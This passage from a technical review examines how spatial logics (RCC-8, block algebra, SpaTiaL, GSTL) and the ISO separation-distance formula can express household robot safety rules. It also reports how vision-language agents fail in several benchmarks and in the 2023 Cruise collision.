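Language models did worse on StepGame as the number of steps rose towards ten. Cohn and Blackwell report that the models did markedly better when they only translated the sentences into logic and a solver worked out the answer. The early scores are hard to interpret because some sentences in the original puzzles misstated the relation, and puzzles labelled as having ten steps often needed fewer.

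*DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and Blackwell, 2025) corrected some of these faults and produced more than 5 million puzzles with up to 100 steps, using a solver to check the answers. The models handled changes in wording fairly well, although they did worse in Swedish than in English or Hindi. But all of them became less accurate as the number of steps increased, even when they only had to translate the puzzles into input for a solver.

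The reason is that one mistranslated sentence can spoil the result. If the model translates "right" as "left" in the example above, the solver gets (−2, 1) and puts the lamp above and to the left of the door. The solver has no way to notice, because the three statements are still consistent. If a model translates each statement correctly with probability p, and the mistakes are independent, it gets all n statements right with probability pⁿ:

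| Accuracy per statement | 10 statements | 50 statements | 100 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

A household safety check seldom needs a chain of 100 steps. The bleach example uses four relations, but a vision-language agent must read them from a picture, which causes more mistakes than translating a plain sentence. If it judged each relation correctly 95% of the time, it would get all four right 81% of the time. Misjudging whether the bottle touches the cupboard's edge would not change the conclusion, but judging the bottle to be in the cupboard when it is in the bread bin would.

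If the agent also judges the spatial relation between the bleach and the bread directly, the solver can catch some of these mistakes, as in the previous section. But each extra judgement can also be wrong, so some of the solver's warnings will be false alarms.

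## Which safety rules can these calculi not express, and what can?

A solver can only use what its notation can state. RCC-8 has no relation for "within a metre", and neither it nor the block algebra has a term for weight, force or speed. Each of the six safety rules has a part that a calculus can state and a part that it can't:

| Rule | What a calculus can state | Calculus | What is left over |
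|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Liquid and electronics | The cup is above the laptop | Block algebra | Whether the cup holds enough liquid to matter |
| (b) Moving a loaded object | The cup touches the tray from above while the tray moves | Block algebra, with Allen's relations for "while" | Whether the tray carries the cup's weight |
| (c) Chemicals and food | The bleach is in a closed container and does not touch the food | RCC-8 | How far "apart" is |
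| (d) Flammables and heat | The towel does not touch the heater | RCC-8 | The distance of 0.91 m, and the temperature |
| (e) Robot and person | The robot does not touch the person | RCC-8 | A distance that depends on both their speeds |
| (f) Cones | The robot stays outside the closed area | RCC-8 | Which cones belong together, and how early to warn |

Rule (f) fits best, because RCC-8 can express all of it once another program has drawn the boundary. Rule (c) also fits fairly well, because RCC-8 can express that a bottle is closed if the designer treats the air in the room as a region. The bottle's hollow touches that air when the cap is off (EC) and doesn't when the cap is on (DC). The robot still has to perceive whether the cap is on.

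The block algebra can also partly express fill level. It distinguishes a full cup from a partly filled one, because the water's top edge is level with the top of the cup's hollow in the first and below it in the second. But it can't distinguish half a cup of water from a few drops, so the designer has to decide whether a safety rule applies to a few drops.

The other gaps are harder to close. Distance, speed and force are quantities, and a program can't check words like "near" and "apart" until they are defined with numbers.

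### A distance that changes with speed

The specification ISO/TS 15066, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers robots that share a workspace with people, and ISO has since moved its contents into the revised standard ISO 10218. It defines a protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before it hits an approaching person. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, give the formula as

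Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

The table works this out for the robot from the first section, which takes 0.1 s to react and brakes at 2.5 m/s².

| Term | Meaning | At 0.5 m/s | At 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | How far the person walks before the robot has stopped | 0.48 m | 1.44 m |
| Sr | How far the robot moves before it reacts | 0.05 m | 0.20 m |
| Ss | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.05 m | 0.80 m |
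| C | How far a hand or foot can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | 0 | 0 |
| Zd | Error in the person's measured position | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Zr | Error in the robot's own position | 0.02 m | 0.02 m |
| Sp | Total | 0.75 m | 2.61 m |

The person's speed is 1.6 m/s, which the specification assumes for anyone whose speed the robot can't measure. It assumes 2.0 m/s when the gap is under 0.5 m. The person keeps walking while the robot brakes, so Sh covers the braking time as well as the reaction time. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* makes this explicit by rewriting the sum with speeds and times:

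Sp = (vr + vh)·t₁ + (vr/2 + vh)·t₂ + C + Zd + Zr

Here vr and vh are the speeds of the robot and the person towards each other, t₁ is the reaction time and t₂ is the braking time. (Bricher and Müller leave out Ss, because their system doesn't stop the robot. It slows the robot until a collision would stay within the specification's limits on force and pressure.)

The last three terms depend on the sensors. C matters most for light curtains, where the standard formula is 8(d − 14) mm for a sensor that detects objects d mm wide. A curtain that detects objects 30 mm wide adds 128 mm. For a depth camera, Bricher and Müller include C in Zd. They measured Zd by comparing the camera's estimates with motion-capture data from markers on one person. Their best method located body parts to within 15 cm in depth at up to 4 m from the camera. At 6 m, the error for some body parts exceeded half a metre,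 which would raise the total at 0.5 m/s from 0.75 m to at least 1.10 m.

So the formula accounts for only some perception errors. Bricher and Müller calculate their error limits from average errors and standard deviations, and individual errors can exceed those limits. Zd also doesn't cover a complete failure to detect a person, which happened in certain poses with one of their four methods.

The reaction time matters even more. Bricher and Müller allow up to 1.4 m for the delay in their camera systems, which is how far a person walks in almost 0.9 s. With that delay, the robot moving at 0.5 m/s would need about 2.4 m. With the 2.6 s that Claude Opus 5.5 took per call in the navigation tests described earlier, it would need 6 m, which is more than most kitchens have.

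The formula also determines whether the robot in the first section's kitchen may carry the cup behind the laptop. On that route, the edge of the cup comes within 0.83 m of the person. If the cup is the nearest part of the robot, the route is acceptable at speeds up to about 0.58 m/s. The robot needs to stay 0.75 m away at 0.5 m/s and 1.27 m away at 1 m/s.

### Enlarging the robot

RCC-8 can express a distance after all if the designer enlarges one of the regions. Let R be the robot's region, and let R+d contain every point within a distance d of it. Then R+d is disconnected from the person exactly when the robot is farther than d from the person. Rule (e) at 0.5 m/s becomes

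DC(R+0.75 m, person)

The warning zone around the cones in an earlier section used the same idea. It also works for rule (d), where one measurement can cover many objects. If the robot has established that a storage box is disconnected from the heater's region enlarged by 0.91 m, any towel inside the box must be more than 0.91 m from the heater, even if the robot has never seen the towel.

Building the region still requires measurement, because someone has to know d and the robot's shape and position. An installer can do this once for a heater fixed to the wall, but the region around a moving robot has to grow and shrink with its speed, from a margin of 0.75 m at 0.5 m/s to 2.61 m at 2 m/s. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* accordingly defines the separation distance for each moment.

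The enlarged region also has to allow for position errors. In the kitchen, the heater is 1.00 m from the wooden table, 9 cm more than the minimum. If the robot's depth estimates can be wrong by 15 cm, a careful designer enlarges the heater by 1.06 m instead of 0.91 m. The enlarged region then overlaps the table, so the robot can't confirm that the rule holds, although it does. Without the extra 15 cm, the robot would report "disconnected", but that answer wouldn't show that the 9 cm margin was smaller than the possible error.

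The calculus can't do arithmetic with these regions either. It can't infer that the region enlarged by 2 m contains the one enlarged by 1 m, so the designer has to supply that fact. The calculus also can't add a gap of 0.3 m to a gap of 0.4 m.

### Touching from above is not support

In rule (b), the block algebra can only approximate "rests on" as contact from above, where the two boxes overlap on both horizontal axes and the bottom of one meets the top of the other. A cup can satisfy this while a gripper still supports all of the cup's weight.

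Contact also doesn't show whether a stack will stay up. Suppose someone slides the tray to the right until it sticks out over the end of the table. The table ends at x = 1.60 m, and the tray now extends from 1.35 to 1.75 m. The tray weighs 0.5 kg, with its centre at 1.55 m, and the cup stands near the outer end, at 1.70 m. The tray stays up if the combined centre of mass is over the table:

| Cup | Weight | Combined centre of mass | Result |
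|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.1 kg | (0.5 × 1.55 + 0.1 × 1.70) / 0.6 = 1.575 m | Stays up |
| Full | 0.5 kg | (0.5 × 1.55 + 0.5 × 1.70) / 1.0 = 1.625 m | Tips over |

Only the weight differs between the two rows. The relations between table, tray and cup are the same in both, so reasoning with those relations alone cannot tell the two cases apart.

*A Qualitative Model for Reasoning about Path and Support* (Jaiswal and Falomir, September 2026), the most recent qualitative work on support, also relies on this calculation. It describes a program for the children's puzzle Camelot Jr., in which the player builds a bridge of blocks between a knight and a princess. The program represents the blocks, their orientations and the knight's possible steps qualitatively. Before placing a block, it checks that at least one grid square directly underneath offers support, such as the ground, a tower or the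 flat top of another block, but not the sloping side of a stair block.

That check only rules out placements that cannot work. Once all the blocks are in place, the program works down from the top, adding up weights and checking whether each combined centre of mass lies between the outermost points of support. If a block rests on two supports, it divides the load between them like a lever, with more going to the nearer one. Jaiswal and Falomir call the model hybrid for this reason.

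They check stability only at the end because a later block can act as a counterweight to an earlier one. That makes sense in a puzzle, but a robot building the same bridge would need every intermediate stage to stand as well. Counterweights also complicate rule (b). If the tray stuck out further, with its centre at 1.65 m, a 0.5 kg jug at 1.50 m could be all that keeps it on the table. Removing the jug before moving the tray, as the rule suggests, would make the tray fall.

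The program works on a flat grid with exact positions and weights, which a household robot would have to estimate. Zhang, Ge and Renz's method from the first section, which calculates the balance of forces from depth images, was about 70% accurate at identifying the objects that others depended on.

### SpaTiaL: relations with a score

Another approach keeps the names of the relations but calculates each one from measurements. *SpaTiaL* (Pek, Schuppe and colleagues, 2023) introduces a logic in which every spatial predicate returns a robustness score, which measures by how much the scene satisfies or violates the predicate. A score of zero or more means the predicate holds.

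Most of the scores use the signed distance sd between two objects, which is the gap between them when they are apart and zero when they touch. When they overlap, sd is minus the distance one of them would have to move to separate them.

| Predicate | Holds when | Score |
|---|---|---|
| closeTo(x, y), with limit ε | The gap is at most ε | ε − sd(x, y) |
| farFrom(x, y), with limit ε | The gap is more than ε | sd(x, y) − ε |
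| enclIn(x, y) | Every point of x lies in y | Minus the largest signed distance from a point of x to y |

A bottle that is at least 5 cm from every side of the cupboard it stands in scores 0.05 for enclIn. If its neck sticks out by 2 cm, it scores −0.02.

"And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher. "Not" reverses the sign. Time works similarly. "Always", written G, takes the lowest score over the whole run, and "eventually" takes the highest. There is also an "until", and each of these operators can have time limits. Rule (e) at 0.5 m/s is then

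G farFrom(robot, person), with ε = 0.75 m

Rule (a) can also be scored by the horizontal gap between the cup and the laptop, since the cup stays higher than the laptop. The table gives both scores in metres for the three kitchen routes, again treating the cup as the nearest part of the robot. On the detours, the cup stays in front of or behind the laptop until it reaches x = 0.10.

| Route | Rule (a) | Rule (e) at 0.5 m/s | Rule (e) at 1 m/s |
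|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the laptop | −0.14 | 0.21 | −0.31 |
| In front of the laptop | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.31 |
| Behind the laptop | 0.06 | 0.08 | −0.44 |

Both detours satisfy rule (a) in the block algebra. The scores also show that both clear the laptop by only 6 cm, less than the depth error of Bricher and Müller's camera, and that the front route leaves more room for the person.

Combining the rules hides some of this. When "and" joins rules (a) and (e), the combined score is the lower of the two, so both detours score 0.06 at 0.5 m/s. Pek and colleagues had this problem when monitoring a person pushing coloured blocks into goal areas. The overall score didn't change while the person moved one red block, because the other red block was further from its goal. Their program therefore also reports the score of each part of the formula. Combining distance with other quantities, such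 as temperature, would make the score harder to interpret, since the lower of 6 cm and 10 °C means very little.

Rule (b) takes slightly more work:

G (rests(cup, tray) → not moved(tray))

SpaTiaL has no predicate for "rests". A designer can approximate it with contact from above, which has the weakness already described. The built-in "above" can't replace it, because it holds whenever the first object isn't entirely below the second. By that definition, the tray and the laptop, side by side on the table, are each above the other.

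Pek and colleagues did define "moved", for a test in which a person had to leave a plate where it was until biscuits and an orange were on it. An object counts as having moved if it is no longer inside its previous outline, enlarged by 25 pixels to allow for camera error. (The printed formula lacks a "not", so it is true when the object has stayed put.)

If the program compares each frame only with the one before, an object can move by almost the full tolerance every frame without counting as having moved. With a tolerance of 1 cm and 30 frames a second, a robot could slide the tray at 0.25 m/s without breaking the rule. Comparing the tray's current position with its position when the cup was put down would fix this.

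The threshold also determines what a vague word means. In drone footage of pedestrians and cyclists, Pek and colleagues checked whether anyone who came too close to someone else was clear of others from one to two seconds later. When "too close" meant that the boxes around them overlapped, 31 of the 66 tracked objects broke the rule. When it meant a gap of up to 15 pixels, 41 did. They chose 15 pixels by looking at distances in the footage. Writing the rule in logic makes this choice visible but doesn't determine which value is right.

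SpaTiaL runs fast enough to monitor a robot, though not at every frame rate. On an ordinary computer, checking the plate task on video with 30 frames a second took 71 ms per frame, over twice the 33 ms available. At 10 frames a second, it took 16 ms of the 100 ms available. Planning is slower, and finding a suitable place for an object can take seconds to minutes. The monitoring tests with blocks and plates used printed markers to locate the objects, so they give little evidence of how reliable the scores would be if a VLM estimated the locations.

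Pek and colleagues acknowledge that the logic covers only space and time, not weight or temperature. They suggest that a designer could add such properties as further signals, each with its own score. Speed could be added in the same way, so that ε varies with the separation distance instead of staying at 0.75 m. The logic also doesn't yet handle hidden objects.

### From an instruction to a formula

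Few people would write such formulas for their own kitchen. In *NL2SpaTiaL*, Luo, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to translate English instructions into SpaTiaL. A model can write the formula directly, or it can first write a tree that shows how the conditions are nested. An ordinary program then checks the tree's structure and converts it into a formula.

The tree helped most when conditions were deeply nested. Each table cell gives the percentage of correct translations, first for direct output and then with the tree.

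| Model | Up to 2 levels | Up to 3 levels | Up to 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 94.2 → 95.8 | 63.1 → 77.3 | 38.5 → 56.1 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 98.4 → 97.9 | 82.6 → 90.1 | 48.9 → 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 97.7 → 99.2 | 86.2 → 92.6 | 58.7 → 73.0 |

GPT-5.2, given five examples but no special training, scored 73.9% on the shallow formulas and 18.0% on the deepest. Adding the tree raised its score on the deepest to 42.0%.

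Safety rules are mostly shallow. Rule (e) is a single predicate inside "always", and rule (b) probably belongs in the middle column, so the trained models would get most rules of this kind right. However, Luo and colleagues made the test instructions by generating random formulas, turning them into stiff English with fixed templates, and having a language model paraphrase the result. Instructions that people write themselves are likely to be less complete.

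The structural check guarantees that a formula is well-formed, but not that it expresses the intended rule. If a model swaps "until" for "always", the formula will still run and produce scores. A program could use the fixed templates to turn each formula back into English for a person to approve before the robot uses it.

Even a correct formula can mean different things in different versions of the logic. Luo and colleagues illustrate "closeTo" with the distance between objects' centres, whereas Pek and colleagues measure the gap between their surfaces. On the route behind the laptop, the centres of the cup and the person are 1.12 m apart, but their surfaces are only 0.83 m apart. Using centres, rule (e) would score 0.37 instead of 0.08, which overstates the margin by the combined radii of the person and the cup.

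Luo and colleagues also used the formulas to choose between movements. A vision-language-action model proposed several short movements, and a program rejected those that broke the formula and picked the one with the highest score. They give examples but don't report how many violations this prevented. The program can only enforce rules that someone has stated, and a request to bring the cup to the left end of the table includes no rule about a laptop.

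### Partial knowledge and exact margins

Graph-based spatial temporal logic (GSTL) is a compromise between the two traditions. *Specification mining and automated task planning for autonomous robots* (Liu, Jiang and Lin, 2020) describes the positions of objects with Allen's relations on three axes, as the block algebra does. GSTL adds numbers for time and distance. Its "always" and "until" can have time limits, so it can state that a hand must hold a plate with a cup on it for one minute. Two objects count as neighbours only if the gap between them is below a set threshold.

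That threshold gives "near" a definite meaning, but the same value applies to every pair of objects, even though the safe distance between a towel and a heater differs from that between bleach and bread. GSTL's formulas are also either true or false, so they can't distinguish a towel 1 cm beyond the threshold from one in the next room.

Liu and colleagues designed the logic so that a robot could learn formulas from videos of people at work. Their program can take a video of a person setting a table and extract the actions, along with the relations that hold before and after each one. This approach is better suited to learning skills than prohibitions, because a video in which a person never carries a drink over a laptop doesn't show whether they were avoiding the laptop or had no reason to go near it. The method also depends on reliable object detection and accurate 3D positions.

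That assumption is the main drawback of putting numbers into the logic. SpaTiaL needs an outline for every object at every time step, and a camera can't supply one for bleach shut in a cupboard. With RCC-8, an agent can still conclude that the bleach and the bread are apart, because the bleach stays inside the bottle and the bottle stays inside the cupboard as long as nobody opens either. People can also check such a conclusion step by step without coordinates.

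For moving objects, though, a numeric score is more useful than a qualitative relation. "Disconnected" stays true until the robot touches the person, while successive scores of 0.21 m and 0.08 m show that the margin is shrinking and how fast. A controller can act on these scores directly, as controllers that use barrier functions do.

A household robot could use both relations and scores. Relations suit things that stay put or are out of sight. They cover most of rule (c), and also rules (d) and (f) once someone has measured the zones. Scores suit the cup and the person, whose positions keep changing. Rule (b) also needs an estimate of weight, which neither approach provides.

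A score's reliability depends on the position estimates used to compute it. In the recordings described earlier, GPT-5.5 sometimes judged a person more than 2 m away to be less than 1 m away. For rule (e) at 0.5 m/s, that error turns a true score of over 1.25 m into one below 0.25 m. This would only make the robot too cautious, but an equal error in the other direction would let it walk into someone while the score showed a comfortable margin.

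## How does a wrong spatial judgement become a dangerous plan?

A robot that carries a full cup over a laptop may have had the wrong positions, or it may have had the right ones and made a bad plan. In the kitchen from the first section, at least five different mistakes lead to the same accident:

| Mistake | In the kitchen |
|---|---|
| The robot misses the object | It doesn't notice the closed laptop, so the straight path looks clear |
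| It misjudges the relation | It sees the laptop but judges that the straight path passes in front of it |
| It puts a correct relation in the wrong place on its map | It sees that the laptop is in the way, but its map shows the laptop 30 cm too far back, and it plans from the map |
| The relation has changed since the robot looked | Someone slides the laptop to the front of the table, and the robot takes the detour in front |
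| The plan ignores the relation | It notes that the laptop is under the straight path and takes that path anyway |

An accident count can't tell these mistakes apart, and better perception would prevent only some of them.

### Objects the robot never saw

*Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (La Malfa, Alon and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a building a VLM sees before it makes a safety decision. Eleven models each steered a robot through 16 simulated buildings during an evacuation alarm. They had to look around, record what they saw and choose the safest room for people to gather in. In the runs below, a separate program kept the record, so no observations were lost. All figures are percentages.

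| Model | Rooms entered | Objects seen | Seen objects recorded correctly | All objects recorded correctly (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98 | 80 | 90 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 | 57 | 77 | 44 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 70 | 59 | 64 | 38 |
| Eight open models (average) | 52 | 39 | 56 | 22 |

"Seen" means the object filled at least 200 pixels of an image, whether or not the model noticed it. A record is correct if it has the right kind of object in the right room. The last column is the product of the two before it.

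Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each stopped early in 74% of these runs, with rooms unvisited and steps remaining. When they had to keep the map in context, they stopped early in 21% and 10% of runs, respectively. Perhaps a written list made the search look finished. To save money, the researchers switched off reasoning for these two models and set it to low for Gemini, so all three might do better in normal use.

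### Two calculations

Even if the robot sees every object, it can misjudge how they relate, and a plan usually depends on many relations at once. Seven objects form 21 pairs, so a plan for clearing a table could easily rely on 20 relations. If a model judges each one correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

On average, the model misjudges one of the 20 relations. Many such errors would be harmless, because no safety rule applies to most pairs of objects on a table. But to get all 20 right 95% of the time, the model would have to judge each relation with 99.7% accuracy.

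Even 95% is a generous estimate of accuracy on difficult questions. *SpatialClaw* (Cho, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) lets VLMs write short programs that call tools for outlining objects and estimating depth. With Gemma 4 31B, an open model, the system averaged 59.9% over 20 spatial tests, 11.2 points above an earlier system that also used tools. With the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, the tools raised the score on one test from 57.2% to 66.1% but lowered it on another from 65.1% to 60.0%.

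For rules about distance, the size of the error matters too. Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 m from a person who is 0.9 m away, and it estimates the distance as 1.2 m:

| | True | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the person | 0.9 m | 1.2 m |
| Score (distance minus 1 m) | −0.1 m | +0.2 m |
| Moving closer | Forbidden | Looks allowed |

The robot is already too close to the person, but its distance estimate leaves 20 cm to spare. If it moves 20 cm closer, it will be 0.7 m from the person while its records show exactly 1 m.

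Any overestimate of more than 10 cm would have hidden this violation. If the person had been 3 m away, an error of 30 cm would not have changed the outcome. A model's average distance error is therefore a poor predictor of how often it will break the rule. That depends on how large its errors are near the limit and whether they are overestimates.

### Why looking again may not help

A natural precaution is to look several times and average the estimates. How well this works depends on whether the errors are correlated, meaning that a look that is too high tends to go with others that are too high. If each estimate has a typical error σ, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two looks, the typical error of the average over n looks is

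σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With σ = 0.30 m, this gives:

| Looks | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| 4 | 0.15 m | 0.24 m | 0.29 m |
| 9 | 0.10 m | 0.22 m | 0.29 m |
| 100 | 0.03 m | 0.21 m | 0.28 m |

Averaging a model's distance estimates over many pictures removes only the error that varies from picture to picture. If the model always judges people in dark clothes to be 30 cm farther away than they are, the average over a hundred pictures will still be 30 cm too far.

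Successive looks at a scene share many sources of error, including the camera, the lighting, the viewpoint and the model's biases. In some of La Malfa and colleagues' runs, darkness or smoke lasted throughout. Dense smoke reduced the share of objects seen by 39 points for the closed models and 25 for the open ones. For the closed models, strong darkness reduced the share of objects in clear view by 12 points, but it reduced the share of seen objects recorded correctly by 31 points. The researchers did not measure how often the same errors recurred from one look to the next, but another picture taken in the same smoke is unlikely to show what the last one missed.

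In the calculation with 20 relations, correlated errors would instead make it more common for every judgement to be right, but the failures would be much worse. If a single cause, such as a dark room, spoiled either all 20 judgements or none, all would be right 95% of the time and all would be wrong the other 5%.

Moving the robot or using another kind of sensor is usually better than taking another picture from the same place, because the new measurement is less likely to contain the same error.

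### Wrong places and old positions

Robots often plan from a stored map, which can be wrong even when the model judged the picture correctly. In the evacuation test, 90% of the entries in Gemini 4 Argon's maps were correct, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 68% for GPT-6 Sol. The incorrect entries were objects placed in the wrong room, duplicates and invented objects. La Malfa and colleagues don't give separate figures for these, so the share due to misplacement is unknown.

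They did isolate one cause of misplacement by making the robot's estimate of its own position drift. An object that the model locates correctly relative to the robot then ends up in the wrong place on the map. Under strong drift, the closed models' position error grew by 23 cm, which is more than the 9 cm by which the heater in the kitchen clears its minimum distance from the table.

A wrong label can also redirect a plan. La Malfa and colleagues took finished runs, swapped the names of the chosen room and another room, and asked the models to choose again with the same objects, doors and current image. The closed models switched to the room that now had the name they had originally chosen in 22% of runs, and the open models did so in 33%. When the researchers repeated the original question instead, the figures were 5% and 9%. The effect was significant for seven of the eleven models and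 absent for Gemini 4 Argon.

There is less evidence about relations that have changed since the robot saw them, because these buildings were static. The closest evidence comes from the July 2026 study by Sima and colleagues, whose system updates only the part of its scene graph that the agent's latest action affects. When they instead rebuilt the whole graph from the current view at every step, a running tap could disappear from the graph once it was out of view. Safe success fell from 48.7% to 40.0%, and the share of "after" conditions met, such as turning off a tap, fell from 89.4% to 72.3%.

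That favours keeping old information, but no people move about in the simulation, so a remembered relation stays true until the agent itself changes something. In a real kitchen, the agent could remember a relation that no longer holds. On the route behind the laptop, the cup has 8 cm to spare from the person at 0.5 m/s. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s would use up that margin in 0.05 s.

### The Cruise collision

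Several of these mistakes combined in a road accident involving a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Cruise (2024) published the investigation, which includes a technical review by the engineering firm Exponent. The taxi used an automated driving system, not a VLM, but the system had to make the same kind of judgement about where a person was relative to the vehicle.

| Seconds from impact | Event |
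|---|---|
| −2.9 | A Nissan with a human driver hits a pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.8 | The pedestrian lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.8 | The car stops, then starts to pull over with her underneath |
| 3.8 | The traction control system reacts to the resistance of her body |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
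| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the impact either. But the dragging happened because the software classed the impact as a side collision, for which its response was to pull over in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape along the side, but here it moved the car with a person beneath it.

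Two further errors contributed. The software's track of the pedestrian no longer matched her real position, which helped cause the wrong classification. The map also had a mislabelled lane edge, so the software did not accept the car's position as a place to stop, even though the car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there.

After the Cruise robotaxi hit the pedestrian, a side camera showed her feet and lower legs until the car came to rest. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) summarised the review as finding that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian, but that doesn't describe what happened after the impact.

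The car finally stopped in response to its wheel-speed sensors, which supplied a different kind of evidence from the cameras, but too late to prevent the dragging. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what.

### Knowing about a hazard and leaving it there

Cruise's software followed its rule but had the wrong spatial relation. VLM agents also make the reverse mistake of getting the relation right but not following the rule. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, April 2026) measured this by giving the same models two jobs in 30 simulated kitchens. As a judge, the model had to say whether the scene contained a hazard and name it. As a robot with a household task, it had to choose the next action, with instructions to deal with any hazard first.

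The six hazards were a metal or flammable object in a microwave; a phone, book or roll of paper towels in a sink; a lit burner; an open fridge; an open cupboard; and an object on a dirty floor. The models received either a picture alone or a picture with true scene data, a text description of the visible objects and their states taken from the simulator. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, for the two Gemini models and two of the strongest open models.

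| Model | Names hazard, picture | Names hazard, with scene data | Fixes hazard, picture | Fixes hazard, with scene data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 92.5 | 33.1 | 60.1 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 41.5 | 77.9 | 20.4 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 39.5 | 60.8 | 7.3 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 35.1 | 57.2 | 10.3 | 19.7 |

Giving the models true scene data made them much better at naming hazards, so they had been missing a lot in the pictures. The data helped them much less with acting on the hazards, and the two Qwen models still left at least 80% of them in place.

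The microwave and sink hazards both depend on one object being inside another. With scene data, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the microwave hazard every time and the sink hazard 86% of the time. It took the right action in 93% of the microwave cases but only 36% of the sink cases. Each percentage comes from about 14 cases, since the test of this model used only 100 examples. Still, the gap in right actions is large, and poor perception of "inside" can't easily explain it, because the scene data supplied that relation in both cases.

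When the models failed, they usually carried on with the task. Across all the models, closing the microwave or switching it on made up 55% of the wrong actions in the microwave scenes, and turning on the tap made up 39% in the sink scenes. In one example, a model reported a phone in the sink as a hazard when acting as judge, but when acting as the robot, it stated that there were no hazards and turned on the tap.

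The scoring somewhat exaggerates the gap between naming hazards and fixing them. To count as fixing a hazard, a model had to give one particular action and also label its purpose as removing a hazard. Naming was easier for a model that reported hazards too often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported one in 87% of safe scenes even with scene data. But the models received a correct history of actions at every step, so their mistakes could not build up as they would in a real run.

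Torres-Fonseca and colleagues also sorted 162 faulty responses by hand:

| Error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named the hazard as judge but ignored it as robot | 55 | 34% |
| Failed to perceive the hazard | 43 | 27% |
| Reported an unrelated or non-existent hazard | 42 | 26% |
| Saw the object but not why it was dangerous | 11 | 7% |
| Lost track of what it had already done | 7 | 4% |
| Gave an answer in the wrong format | 4 | 2% |

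Perception errors came mostly from runs without scene data. Many of the imaginary hazards came from runs with scene data, where the model misread the description. One model listed dropping a kettle on a hot stove as a hazard, even though the robot was far from the stove and the stove was off. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the 162 responses, so the shares are only a rough guide to how common each error is.

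### Getting the planner to use what the model knows

In some scenes, it helped to run the same model twice, first as a judge and then as a robot given the judge's answer. Qwen3-VL-32B's success rate rose from 0.7% to 71.1% for microwaves but fell from 71.2% to 43.7% for burners. Its average rose from 19.7% to 32.5%, well below the 57.2% of hazards it could name.

Sima and colleagues' study supports the same conclusion. As an earlier section reported, having Qwen3-VL-8B describe the spatial relations before planning barely improved its safety. Using the graph to tell it which safety rule applied raised safe success from 18.4% to 28.1%, and adding advice on how and when to act raised it to 48.7%. Timing matters because a task may temporarily require a hazard, such as a running tap. Early versions of the advice led the agent to turn off the tap before the cup was full.

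Experiments on models' internal activations also suggest that information a model represents can fail to affect its choice of action. *CARD* (Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling, 2026) gave four small open VLMs a grid game in which the right move depends on whether a player has seen a partner act. A probe could read this from the models' activations with 78% to 94% accuracy. Strengthening the signal in Qwen2-VL, Gemma 4 and LLaVA-NeXT shifted the results on a question about what the player had seen by 15 to 41 points, but shifted the choice of move by at most 5. The information was about what another player knew rather than where objects were, so the result is only suggestive for spatial rules.

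Newer models still have this problem. Gemini 4 Argon had the best maps in the evacuation test, but in 26% of its runs with notes, it chose a room even though it had entered another that was at least as good on all four criteria and better on one. The criteria were visible hazards, ease of access, floor space and whether the room was a corridor.

### Naming an obstacle and getting past it

*VLAN* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026), a navigation test, groups runs by whether the model's perception was correct and whether its action succeeded. Seven open models with 3 to 11 billion parameters planned routes through scenes reconstructed from real videos. Perception counted as correct if the model's written output named the right category of obstacle. An action succeeded if the planned route reached the goal without a collision. The table gives the percentage of runs in each group, rounded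 to whole numbers, so some rows don't add up to 100.

| Model | Named it, succeeded | Named it, failed | Misnamed it, succeeded | Misnamed it, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29 | 16 | 33 | 21 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 27 | 12 | 38 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17 | 13 | 40 | 30 |
| Idefics3-8B | 15 | 10 | 40 | 34 |
| Molmo2-8B | 5 | 10 | 24 | 61 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5 | 17 | 20 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5 | 23 | 9 | 63 |

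Models succeeded about as often when they misnamed the obstacle as when they named it correctly. Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded in 64% of the runs where it named the obstacle correctly and 61% of those where it did not. No model's success rate was more than 7 points higher with correct naming, and Llama did slightly better when it got the name wrong. Every model misnamed the obstacle in most of its failures, but also in most of its successes, so the misnaming in failed runs is not enough to show that perception is the main problem.

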